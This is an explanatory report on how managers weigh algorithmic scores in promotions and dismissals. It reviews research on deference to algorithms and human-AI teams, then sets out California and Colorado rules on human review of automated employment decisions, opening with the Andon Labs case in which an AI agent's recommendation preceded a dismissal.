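Andon Labs, an AI research company, put an AI agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. A dismissal there made news in August 2026 because the company attributed it to the software. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's blog post of 14 August, which described the case as the first the company knew of in which "an AI boss has fired a human employee". The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

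Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. It then lost track of the handbook and kept excusing the employee. Andon Labs' staff told it to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether this person was "really the right fit".

Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning. Corbeels (2026) recounts in *AI-Informed Dismissal* that Luna recommended dismissal after a human manager described earlier conversations about the employee's performance and asked again about fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires, whose reporter visited the shop, adds in *The first human fired by AI* (2026) that Luna had advised dismissing the employee in a conversation, so a human had to do it. A co-worker confirmed the firing.

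The people had already shaped Luna's output by the time it influenced them. Some of what they told Luna was relevant evidence, since a history of warnings is a good reason to do more than issue another. But repeatedly asking whether someone is the right fit also hints at the answer, and nobody can now separate the effect of the hint from that of the evidence. A manager who asks a chatbot about an employee, dislikes the reply and adds more complaints is influencing the output in the same way.

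The final human review may not have added much. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the company says human managers step in only when the AI's decision is illegal or unethical. Reviewers who kept to that standard would approve a mistaken dismissal as long as it was legal and ethical.

The dismissal was probably reasonable, and the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. It was also a single event in an experiment that brought the company considerable publicity. Andon Labs employed the shop's staff, prompted the review, supplied the history, approved the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, yet the press still ran headlines that an AI had fired someone. People can easily attribute a company's decision to an AI in ordinary workplaces too, and a manager with a weaker case for dismissal could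 use a chatbot's agreement to shift responsibility.

### When people reject the algorithm instead

Some well-known experiments found the opposite of deference. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants forgave the human's mistakes more easily than the model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

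In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical numerical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants generally moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and people who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

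These findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who turned against the model had seen it fail, whereas those in *Algorithm Appreciation* got advice without learning how accurate it was. *Algorithm Aversion* also measured whether people chose in advance to rely on a model, while *Algorithm Appreciation* measured how far they moved their estimates towards the advice, which people can do without making a deliberate choice. A manager who votes against buying a scoring tool might still rate Dana closer to its score after seeing it.

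Whether managers defer to a score therefore seems to depend most on whether they have seen the tool make a mistake, whether they had already formed their own judgement when they saw its output, and how much they trust their own expertise. The evidence is weakest for expertise. Professional forecasters resisted advice in Logg's study, but hiring experience made no difference in Wilson's, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were no better at resisting the discriminatory system than the fair one.

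The first two conditions mostly favour deference in promotion and termination decisions. The score usually arrives before the manager has a view. Its mistakes about dismissed employees stay hidden because those employees are no longer there to prove it wrong. A poor promotion may take a year to become obvious, and by then the manager can blame the workload, the team or the market.

The errors managers notice tend to be clerical, such as a layoff list that includes someone who resigned in March. A mistake like that can make a whole department distrust a tool, although it reveals little about whether the other rankings are sound. A badly chosen weight, like the one that counts Dana's operation against her, produces a list with no visible errors.

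## When a manager's judgement improves on the score

A manager who stops deferring to scores won't necessarily make better decisions. Psychologists have compared human predictions with those of simple formulas for more than seventy years, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. If the same is true of promotions and dismissals, a course that encourages managers to trust their own judgement could make those decisions worse.

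### Formulas against judgement

The studies compare two ways of combining information. A mechanical method applies one formula to everyone, as the insurer does when it weights volume, accuracy and attendance. In a holistic method, someone reviews the facts and forms an overall view, alone or in a meeting.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average than human judgement. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface by Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book made the comparison famous, which says people had done better in no more than 5% of the studies. That leaves roughly half the studies with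 little difference between the two.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) provides the closest evidence to a promotion decision. It covers 17 studies in which people and formulas predicted success at work or in education. The information available to each was matched as closely as possible, and where it differed, the people usually had more. The figures below are validities, which are correlations between predictions and later outcomes. The strictest estimate allows for a formula predicting less well in a new group than in the group it was fitted to.

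| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The formula has a large advantage in predicting job performance on either estimate. Its advantage in predicting advancement, which is more relevant here, disappears on the strictest estimate. The advancement result comes from five samples, which is too few to be conclusive, and some of them measured potential for advancement rather than performance in the bigger job. None of the 17 studies tested predictions of whom an employer should dismiss.

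The experts in these studies knew the jobs and the organisations. According to Kuncel and colleagues, the experts lost accuracy mainly through inconsistency, because people give the same fact more weight for one candidate than for the next. In earlier research they cite, psychologists fitted a formula to an expert's own past judgements. The formula predicted better than the expert because it applied the expert's average weights every time.

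They also point out that such formulas predict about as well with many different weights, as long as none has the wrong sign. But a change of weights that barely affects how well the scores predict across fifty people can still move one of them over a cut-off. Dana's score went from 37 to 53 when the weights changed.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happens when managers can overrule a score. Fifteen firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job, something like data entry or call-centre work, introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms told managers to consider the result but left the choice to them. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. That mattered because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training.

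The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. This is the opposite of what would be expected if managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful that the test had missed, rather than because of bias or mistakes.

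Hoffman and colleagues then looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed roughly 14% longer than the red one. Those passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Exceptions also brought no clear gain in output per hour, which the firms recorded for about a quarter of hires, so there is little sign that managers were trading length of service for productivity.

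The firms' data in the study didn't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had said no. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill all the vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely. The result also describes managers who overruled the test often, and some of their individual exceptions may have been right.

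Applying the study to Dana takes more care. The recruiters were judging strangers for solitary, repetitive work, and generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private knowledge to be worth more in complex jobs. Dana's manager has watched her work for years and knows far more than a recruiter could, but has also had years to form friendships and grudges. We can't tell from the study whether the knowledge or the personal feelings would matter more.

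### The broken leg

Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. In his example, a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

The broken leg is an easy case because anyone can check it, it almost completely determines the outcome, and it is too rare for the formula to account for it. Most of what managers know about their staff isn't like this, and Meehl worried that people who are free to make exceptions make too many. Kuncel and colleagues cite research that supports him, which found that once a formula has used the available facts, human judgement usually adds almost no insight.

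If a score is right about four employees in five, a new fact makes it more likely wrong than right only when the fact is more than four times as common among people the score gets wrong as among people it gets right. That multiple is the fact's likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the initial odds that the score is wrong, 1 to 4, gives the new odds. If the manager's sense that Dana is "committed" has a ratio of 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the chance that the score is wrong rises from 20% to 27%. A fact with a ratio of 20 would raise it to 83%.

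Whether 27% is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In an ordinary dismissal, the company could keep the person without dismissing anyone else. If wrongly dismissing a good employee does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping a poor one, the company should hold off whenever the chance that the score is wrong exceeds 25%. The manager's impression would be just enough, provided it really is that informative. In the insurer's layoff, keeping Dana means dismissing someone else. The two mistakes then do about the same harm, so the threshold returns to 50% and the manager needs much stronger evidence, closer to a broken leg.

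Dana's operation looks like one, but it calls for a different response. It doesn't reveal anything about her future that the formula couldn't know. It shows that two of the formula's inputs are wrong. Suppose that over the weeks she was due at work, she was at the 60th percentile for attendance and the 45th for claims closed. The insurer's own weights then give

0.5 × 45 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 56.5

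instead of 37. The manager has corrected the inputs and let the formula do the rest, which keeps the consistency that makes formulas accurate. The same correction is due to anyone else on the list who took leave.

Dana's mentoring is harder to weigh. It is specific, and her colleagues could confirm it, but other people in the department probably help new starters too. A manager who credits only Dana is rewarding her because her mentoring happened to be visible. If the insurer values mentoring, it should ask about it for all fifty employees.

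### Top sellers and "high potentials"

A formula's advantage applies only to the outcome it predicts. In *The Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) examined almost 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms and found that companies relied on sales figures to choose managers, although those figures measured performance in a different job. Someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Yet among workers who became managers, those who had sold twice as much as their peers saw their subordinates' sales improve 7.5% less.

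Benson and colleagues attribute this pattern to the standards firms applied, not to sales ability making people worse managers. Firms promoted weak sellers only if they looked like exceptional managers, but promoted star sellers with much less managerial promise. They may have done this because the hope of promotion motivates people to sell. Firms that paid more in commission and bonuses had another way to reward top sellers, and they relied less on sales when choosing managers.

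The sales figures were accurate, so checking them would not have exposed the problem. Someone had to notice that they measured selling rather than the ability to manage. But the data also showed that workers who often shared credit for a sale with colleagues tended to become better managers, and the firms weren't any more likely to promote them. That supports changing the formula at least as much as it supports giving managers more freedom.

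Many companies try to solve this problem by asking managers to judge an employee's potential separately from performance. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied the results for 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retailer. Supervisors there used a Nine Box grid to rate each person low, medium or high for current performance and for future potential.

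Women got better performance ratings than men but were 28% less likely to get the highest rating for potential. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and the difference in potential ratings explained up to half of that gap. MIT Sloan reports that moving from medium to high potential was associated with a 75% higher likelihood of promotion, compared with 27% for the same step in performance.

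The women's later results did not justify their lower ratings. They outperformed men who had received the same potential ratings and were less likely to leave the company. Later performance ratings are also subjective, but sales records for some employees showed women doing better too. Supervisors still rated the women's potential lower the following year. Benson and colleagues found some evidence that supervisors gave higher ratings to men they feared losing.

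In the researchers' calculations, ignoring both potential ratings and gender nearly closed the promotion gap, but the people selected would have performed less well, because the biased ratings still contained useful information. Raising the potential ratings of women who were already top performers closed the gap and improved predicted performance. An employer could hardly copy that adjustment, since US law generally forbids treating employees differently by sex, and supervisors could cancel it out by giving those women lower ratings.

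The sales firms would have benefited from someone asking whether the number suited the job. Managers at the retailer did consider the future job, but they relied on an impression and overlooked good evidence. A manager who doubts a readiness score therefore does better to look for specific evidence relevant to the new role, such as how someone ran a project or trained a colleague, than to form their own impression of "potential".

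### People and AI together

None of the studies so far tested people working with modern AI. On average, a manager and an AI tool together don't outperform whichever of the two does better alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They measured differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

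One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the advice.

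These experiments mostly predate current chatbots. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone), an update covering 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments.

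In the 2024 review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The result agrees with older research on formulas, in which Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at collecting information and should leave combining it to a formula. In most of the reviewed experiments, the person and the AI each made the complete decision and the person then chose between the two, which is also how a manager normally uses a score.

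The form of the output may matter too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how reliably their stated confidence was lower when they were wrong. The more reliable this was, the more often a participant working with the AI outperformed both the participant alone and the AI alone. The 2024 review found that showing confidence made no significant difference on average, perhaps because a confidence figure helps only if it is low when the AI is wrong. The insurer's list has no confidence figures, so its red cells all look equally certain.

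The two reviews could make these comparisons because every experiment they included had a numerical measure of performance. Nobody has a comparable measure of who should lead a claims team, so an employer usually can't know whether its managers or its tool would do better alone. The employer can still divide the work sensibly, because the tool is probably better at comparing fifty people on volume and accuracy, and the manager is better placed to find out whether those figures are right and what they leave out.

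### Reasons owed to the employee

Even if a tool predicted performance perfectly, one could still argue that a manager should not dismiss Dana without telling her why and listening to her answer. On this view, a dismissal is something the company does to her, so she can reasonably expect someone to justify it in terms of her own work. Telling her "You ranked 43rd" doesn't do that, because it doesn't explain what she did badly or which business need her job no longer meets.

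A hearing also lets her question whether dismissal is the right response to the facts. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that public employees with a legal right to keep their jobs must get notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before dismissal. It reasoned that even when the facts are clear, there may be doubt about whether dismissal is necessary. Most private-sector employees in the US have no such constitutional right, but the argument applies equally to them.

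A company can use the most accurate score available and still hold a hearing to explain it and correct its errors. A fair hearing is little comfort to an employee whom a less accurate manager has wrongly dismissed, and hearings favour people who argue well, or whom the manager likes, over a quiet colleague with a better record. These are good reasons to use consistent criteria and to offer everyone at risk the same hearing, but they don't justify skipping it.

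This argument supports Dana's claim to an explanation and to a hearing from someone who could change the result, but it doesn't entitle the manager to overrule the score on instinct. It is weaker for promotions because unsuccessful candidates keep their jobs, though they too have an interest in knowing which factors counted.

Hearings are also useful because asking Dana is the easiest way to learn about her operation and her mentoring, which the claims system never recorded.

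### Which overrides the evidence supports

The safest way to override a score is to correct an input and recalculate, as with Dana's leave. The next safest is to rely on a specific fact that the tool didn't have, that someone else could check, and that would greatly affect the outcome. Such facts can also count against an employee. A productivity score doesn't cover theft or harassment, so a manager who confirms either can rightly dismiss even the top-ranked employee.

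If a score measures the wrong thing, as sales figures did when used to choose managers, the problem affects everyone it ranks. The manager should raise the problem with whoever is responsible for the tool, or set the score aside for everyone being considered. Ignoring the score only for a favoured candidate brings back the inconsistency that makes human judgement less accurate.

When two people's scores differ by less than the usual error, a manager can choose the lower scorer with little loss of accuracy. But participants in Wilson's hiring experiment adopted an AI's racial bias when choosing between equally good candidates, and a manager's own bias could just as easily decide a near-tie. It is safer to decide by a criterion fixed in advance, such as accuracy on audited files, than by a general preference.

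The evidence gives little support to overrides based on an overall impression, a sense of someone's "fit" or potential, or a feeling that one fact should count more for this person. Managers will sometimes be right about these things. For those who want to keep some room for judgement, Kuncel and colleagues suggest starting from the formula's result, making only limited adjustments and writing down the reason for each. They expect the largest gain from averaging several people's judgements, since individual inconsistencies partly cancel out.

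An employer can also test whether its own managers' overrides improve results. Using Hoffman's method, it could check whether the managers who override the score most often get better or worse results. It would need to pool many decisions, because one manager makes only a few a year. For dismissals, it can learn only from the employees it keeps, such as Dana if her manager keeps her despite her rank.

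## California and Colorado rules on who made the decision

From 2027, employers in California and Colorado may have to show what a manager did beyond reading a score. California's rules are in part of its privacy regulations and in SB 947, an employment law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Colorado's are in Senate Bill 26-189 and the detailed rules its attorney general adopted under it in November. California's civil-rights regulations also cover automated tools, but they concern discrimination rather than how much a person contributed to a decision.

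These laws differ in how much a score can influence a decision before the employer has any obligation to the employee, and in whether they cover promotions. None of them requires a manager to disagree with the software.

| | California privacy regulations | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement reportedly on hold |
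| Trigger | The output decides without adequate human involvement | The employer relies solely or primarily on the output | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| What a person must do | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Corroborate the output | Review the decision afterwards if the employee asks |
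| If nobody does it | The employer owes notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | The employer may not use the output, and faces penalties if it does | The attorney general can bring a consumer-protection case |
| Promotion | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Termination | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### California's three-part test

The privacy regulations apply when a tool processes personal information and substantially replaces a human decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that this means using the tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

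Dana's manager has the authority, but a manager who opens only the spreadsheet has not analysed any other relevant information, and one who doesn't know what goes into the 37 can't interpret it. Training is legally important because the rules require managers to understand the output. If two managers follow the same list to the same result, the regulations could cover only the decision made by the manager who didn't understand the list.

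If the insurer fails the test, it counts as using automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is allowed but brings several duties. It must tell employees beforehand how the tool works, what kind of output it produces, whether that output is the sole factor in the decision, and what the human's role is. If an employee asks, it must explain how the tool processed their information and disclose the output. It must also either let employees opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some tools that only assess ability to perform are exempt from the opt-out duty, but this exemption is for hiring and admissions, so it wouldn't apply to Dana.

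According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must give the notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The insurer has been collecting Dana's claims logs all year. If it sends no notice because it expects managers to review each case properly, and her manager then signs the list without reading it, the insurer can no longer give the notice on time.

Under the regulations, employment decisions include hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. The regulations apply only to businesses that California's privacy law already covers. These businesses have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make most of their revenue by selling or sharing such information. A small employer could therefore use scores to promote and dismiss people without having to notify anyone under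 these regulations. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce them.

### SB 947 and the duty to corroborate

SB 947 covers fewer decisions but more employers. It applies only to discipline and termination, so a company could let a readiness score choose every team leader without breaching it. But it has no minimum company size and also covers public bodies. Its definition of an automated decision system (ADS) includes any process based on AI, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a simplified output, such as a score, when that output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. Dana's ranking would probably qualify, even though it uses only multiplication.

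The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an ADS to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on the output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work product, managers' evaluations, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision.

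The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". The insurer would clearly be relying solely on its list if a red cell automatically triggered a dismissal letter. A manager who starts from the red cells and follows them unless there is an obvious reason not to is probably relying on them primarily. A manager who reads the audited files, asks the team leaders and treats the rank as one input among several probably has no duty to corroborate the rank. A court or the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, will have to settle the cases in between.

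The corroboration duty has a serious weakness, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Someone who checks Dana's rank against the claims system will find that she closed few files and missed six weeks. The figures match, but the rank still penalizes her for having an operation. A reviewer who opened her leave record would have good reason to find the rank misleading, and the insurer could not then use it. The law doesn't require the reviewer to open that record. It also sets no minimum time or training for reviewers and doesn't require them to be independent of the manager who made the decision.

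Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier press release from the bill's author, described a requirement for "independent verification" and a ban on using workers' personal information to predict what they will do. The enacted text contains neither in that form. Its only mention of prediction is a ban on predicting, and acting against, workers' exercise of their legal rights. A separate provision forbids using an ADS to infer characteristics that California's civil-rights law protects. Trainers who rely on summaries from the spring or summer of 2026 could easily teach the wrong rule.

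An employer that relied primarily on an output must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name someone the employee can contact, and explain that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the tool used. The confirmation matters most to the manager, because if nobody corroborated the output, the company has put a false statement in writing.

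The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue, and either may seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If ten uncorroborated dismissals counted as ten violations, the insurer would owe $5,000 in civil penalties. The law gives employees no express right to sue, though some may try to recover the penalties through California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers pursue certain Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf.

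The burden of proof may matter more than the penalty. Once someone shows that the employer used an ADS to make the decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the ADS or that it followed the corroboration and notice rules. If a manager weighed everything fairly but kept no record, the company might be unable to show either.

If the dismissal at Andon Market in San Francisco had taken place under SB 947, it would have been easy to corroborate from the employee's attendance record. It would have been harder to determine whether the company relied primarily on the recommendation from Luna, its AI agent, after people had steered Luna towards it. If so, the company would have had to give the employee a written notice. If not, it would have had to be ready to prove that people made the decision.

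Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, SB 7 would have required employers to notify job applicants as well as workers, and banned some uses of AI outright. JD Supra's *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026 (and Beyond)* adds that it would have covered scheduling as well as discipline and termination. Newsom said the bill was overbroad, duplicated existing regulation and could harm business. He objected in part to the burden of its notices, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). SB 947 keeps only the notice that follows a decision, and only for discipline and termination.

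Large employers in California will have to follow both SB 947 and the privacy regulations. An employer that gives the SB 947 notice needn't send similar notices under most other state laws, but a business covered by the privacy law must still follow the privacy regulations. The two sets of rules can also treat the same decision differently. Suppose Dana's manager understands the score, reads her files, has authority to keep her and still gives her rank the most weight. That is human involvement under the privacy regulations, so their ADMT duties don't apply. It is also primary reliance under SB 947, so the insurer must corroborate the output and notify her.

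### Which employees and tools Colorado covers

Colorado's law applies to scores with much less influence. *Senate Bill 26-189* defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Most duties begin when the output *materially influences* a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to, selection for, or pay in an area such as employment. To meet that test, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or recommending someone. The law has no revenue threshold, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it covers nonprofits.

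The definition doesn't require AI, but it excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning or language model. That exclusion might apply if an analyst at the insurer had typed the three weights into an ordinary spreadsheet. It probably doesn't apply to the insurer's actual list, because a separate tool calculated the scores and ranks before the analyst exported them.

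The definition also partly excludes chatbots. It leaves out those used solely to summarise or organise notes for human review. It also leaves out general-purpose chatbots that answer questions, but only if nobody intends them for a consequential decision and their usage policy prohibits that use. A manager who asks ChatGPT which of ten employees to dismiss seems to intend it for such a decision. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, the law will probably cover most public and business AI systems, though not every decision that involves one.

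It is not obvious from the text whether the law covers existing staff. It protects a "consumer", a term that expressly includes an employee. It applies to "employment or an employment opportunity", followed by the words "that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". Read narrowly, that phrase could limit the law to hiring, since neither a promotion nor a dismissal creates such a relationship.

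The narrow reading is hard to defend for termination. The law defines an adverse outcome to include a decision that "terminates" or "revokes" someone's access to an opportunity, and a dismissed employee has lost access to employment. Promotion is less certain because the law doesn't mention it. But a promotion is usually selection for a better-paid job, and the law covers both selection and compensation. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reads the law as covering hiring, promotions and firing. An employer would be wise to assume the same until a court rules otherwise.

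In *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, the law firm Littler reads the law as excluding independent contractors, as well as applicants and employees who don't live in Colorado. The exclusion for non-residents may not always hold, because the definition of a consumer also includes any individual whose opportunity "in Colorado" an employer evaluates.

### The presumption that a score mattered

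The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make it much harder to argue that a score had no influence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the result. The law's duties then apply unless the employer can rebut the presumption. The presumption doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong or that the decision was discriminatory.

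To do that, the employer needs evidence about the person who decided:

- They carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had the relevant expertise.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The last item has changed since the first draft. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes an August version in which the presumption arose only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, so a manager who rejected the top-ranked candidate would not have faced it. In the rules Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough to raise the presumption, and departing from the score is one kind of evidence against the presumption.

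In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. Staney also cites a later summary in which Fisher Phillips warns that an employer can't rebut the presumption just by pointing out that a person made the final decision.

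The example doesn't include promotions or dismissals, but the same reasoning should apply to any decision the law covers. Dana's manager would struggle to show that three minutes was enough time to analyse her files. To fix that, the employer would have to schedule a longer meeting or spread the cases among more people, rather than give the manager a fuller checklist.

The evidence that rebuts the presumption shows that a review took place, but it doesn't show whether the score affected that review. A manager who sees Dana's score of 37 first and then spends an hour on her files could satisfy every item about time, authority and independent analysis and still judge her too harshly because of the number. A dated judgement recorded before the manager opens the score would be better evidence, because the score could not have influenced it. The presumption would still apply, because the manager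 would have seen the score before the decision was final.

A successful rebuttal exempts the decision from the law's notice, explanation and review duties. That gives employers a reason to make careful decisions, but relying on it is risky because it depends on what each manager did in each case. The notice required before a decision is easy to give, since a prominent public posting is enough. An employer can post it for every decision that uses a score, and then need not predict which managers will be able to prove an independent review.

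### Review after an adverse outcome

SB 26-189 also defines *meaningful human review*, which is easy to confuse with the evidence that rebuts the presumption. That evidence concerns what the original manager did before deciding, whereas an employee can request meaningful human review after a covered tool has materially influenced a decision that went against them. The statute doesn't require this review before every dismissal, and it requires it afterwards only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

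The employer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, be "trained to conduct the review", and not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the main factors behind it. The vendor doesn't have to reveal its source code or other trade secrets for this purpose.

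Colorado's regime is the only one of the three that explicitly makes training a condition. The definition doesn't specify what the training must contain, though its other parts suggest a minimum. A reviewer who can't explain why the insurer's list penalises medical leave doesn't understand the list's limitations. The law also requires developers to give employers instructions for meaningful human review where applicable, and trainers can ask vendors for these instructions.

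A reviewer may agree with the score. "Default" refers to how the reviewer reaches the result, so a reviewer who reads Dana's files, checks her leave and still upholds the dismissal has complied. Restoring her job without considering any evidence would not comply.

If the insurer is in Colorado and dismisses Dana, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain her rights, within 30 days. The attorney general's August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* is no longer current, but it shows how specific the department wanted employers to be. In one example, an employer told an unsuccessful candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. Under the draft, a reference to "internal standards or policies" would have been too vague.

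If Dana asks for more information, the insurer has 15 days to provide it, according to Staney. If she asks for a human review, the insurer must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist in it. She can also have factually wrong personal data corrected, but the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She could therefore correct a record that lists her medical leave as unexplained absence, but she could not demand that the insurer change her score of 37, because the reviewer decides whether it should change.

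If the law covers promotions, these duties could matter even more there. If an employee lost a promotion because a colleague had a higher readiness score, the employer would have to disclose the tool's role, and the employee could ask for a review.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, through the state's consumer-protection act, and employees can't sue under it. Until 1 January 2030, employers have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated, according to a Chinese-language news summary by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

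### The xAI lawsuit and federal pre-emption

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it that day. On 3 December 2026, Staney said that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that enforcement was still on hold because of a lawsuit over the law's predecessor.

That predecessor, SB 24-205, was a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with an equal-protection claim (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises the argument that the law would pressure employers and other users of AI to remove every disparity from AI outputs, so adjusting results by demographic group would become the standard way to comply in practice.

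Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that under the order, alleged violations cannot be investigated or penalized until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect.

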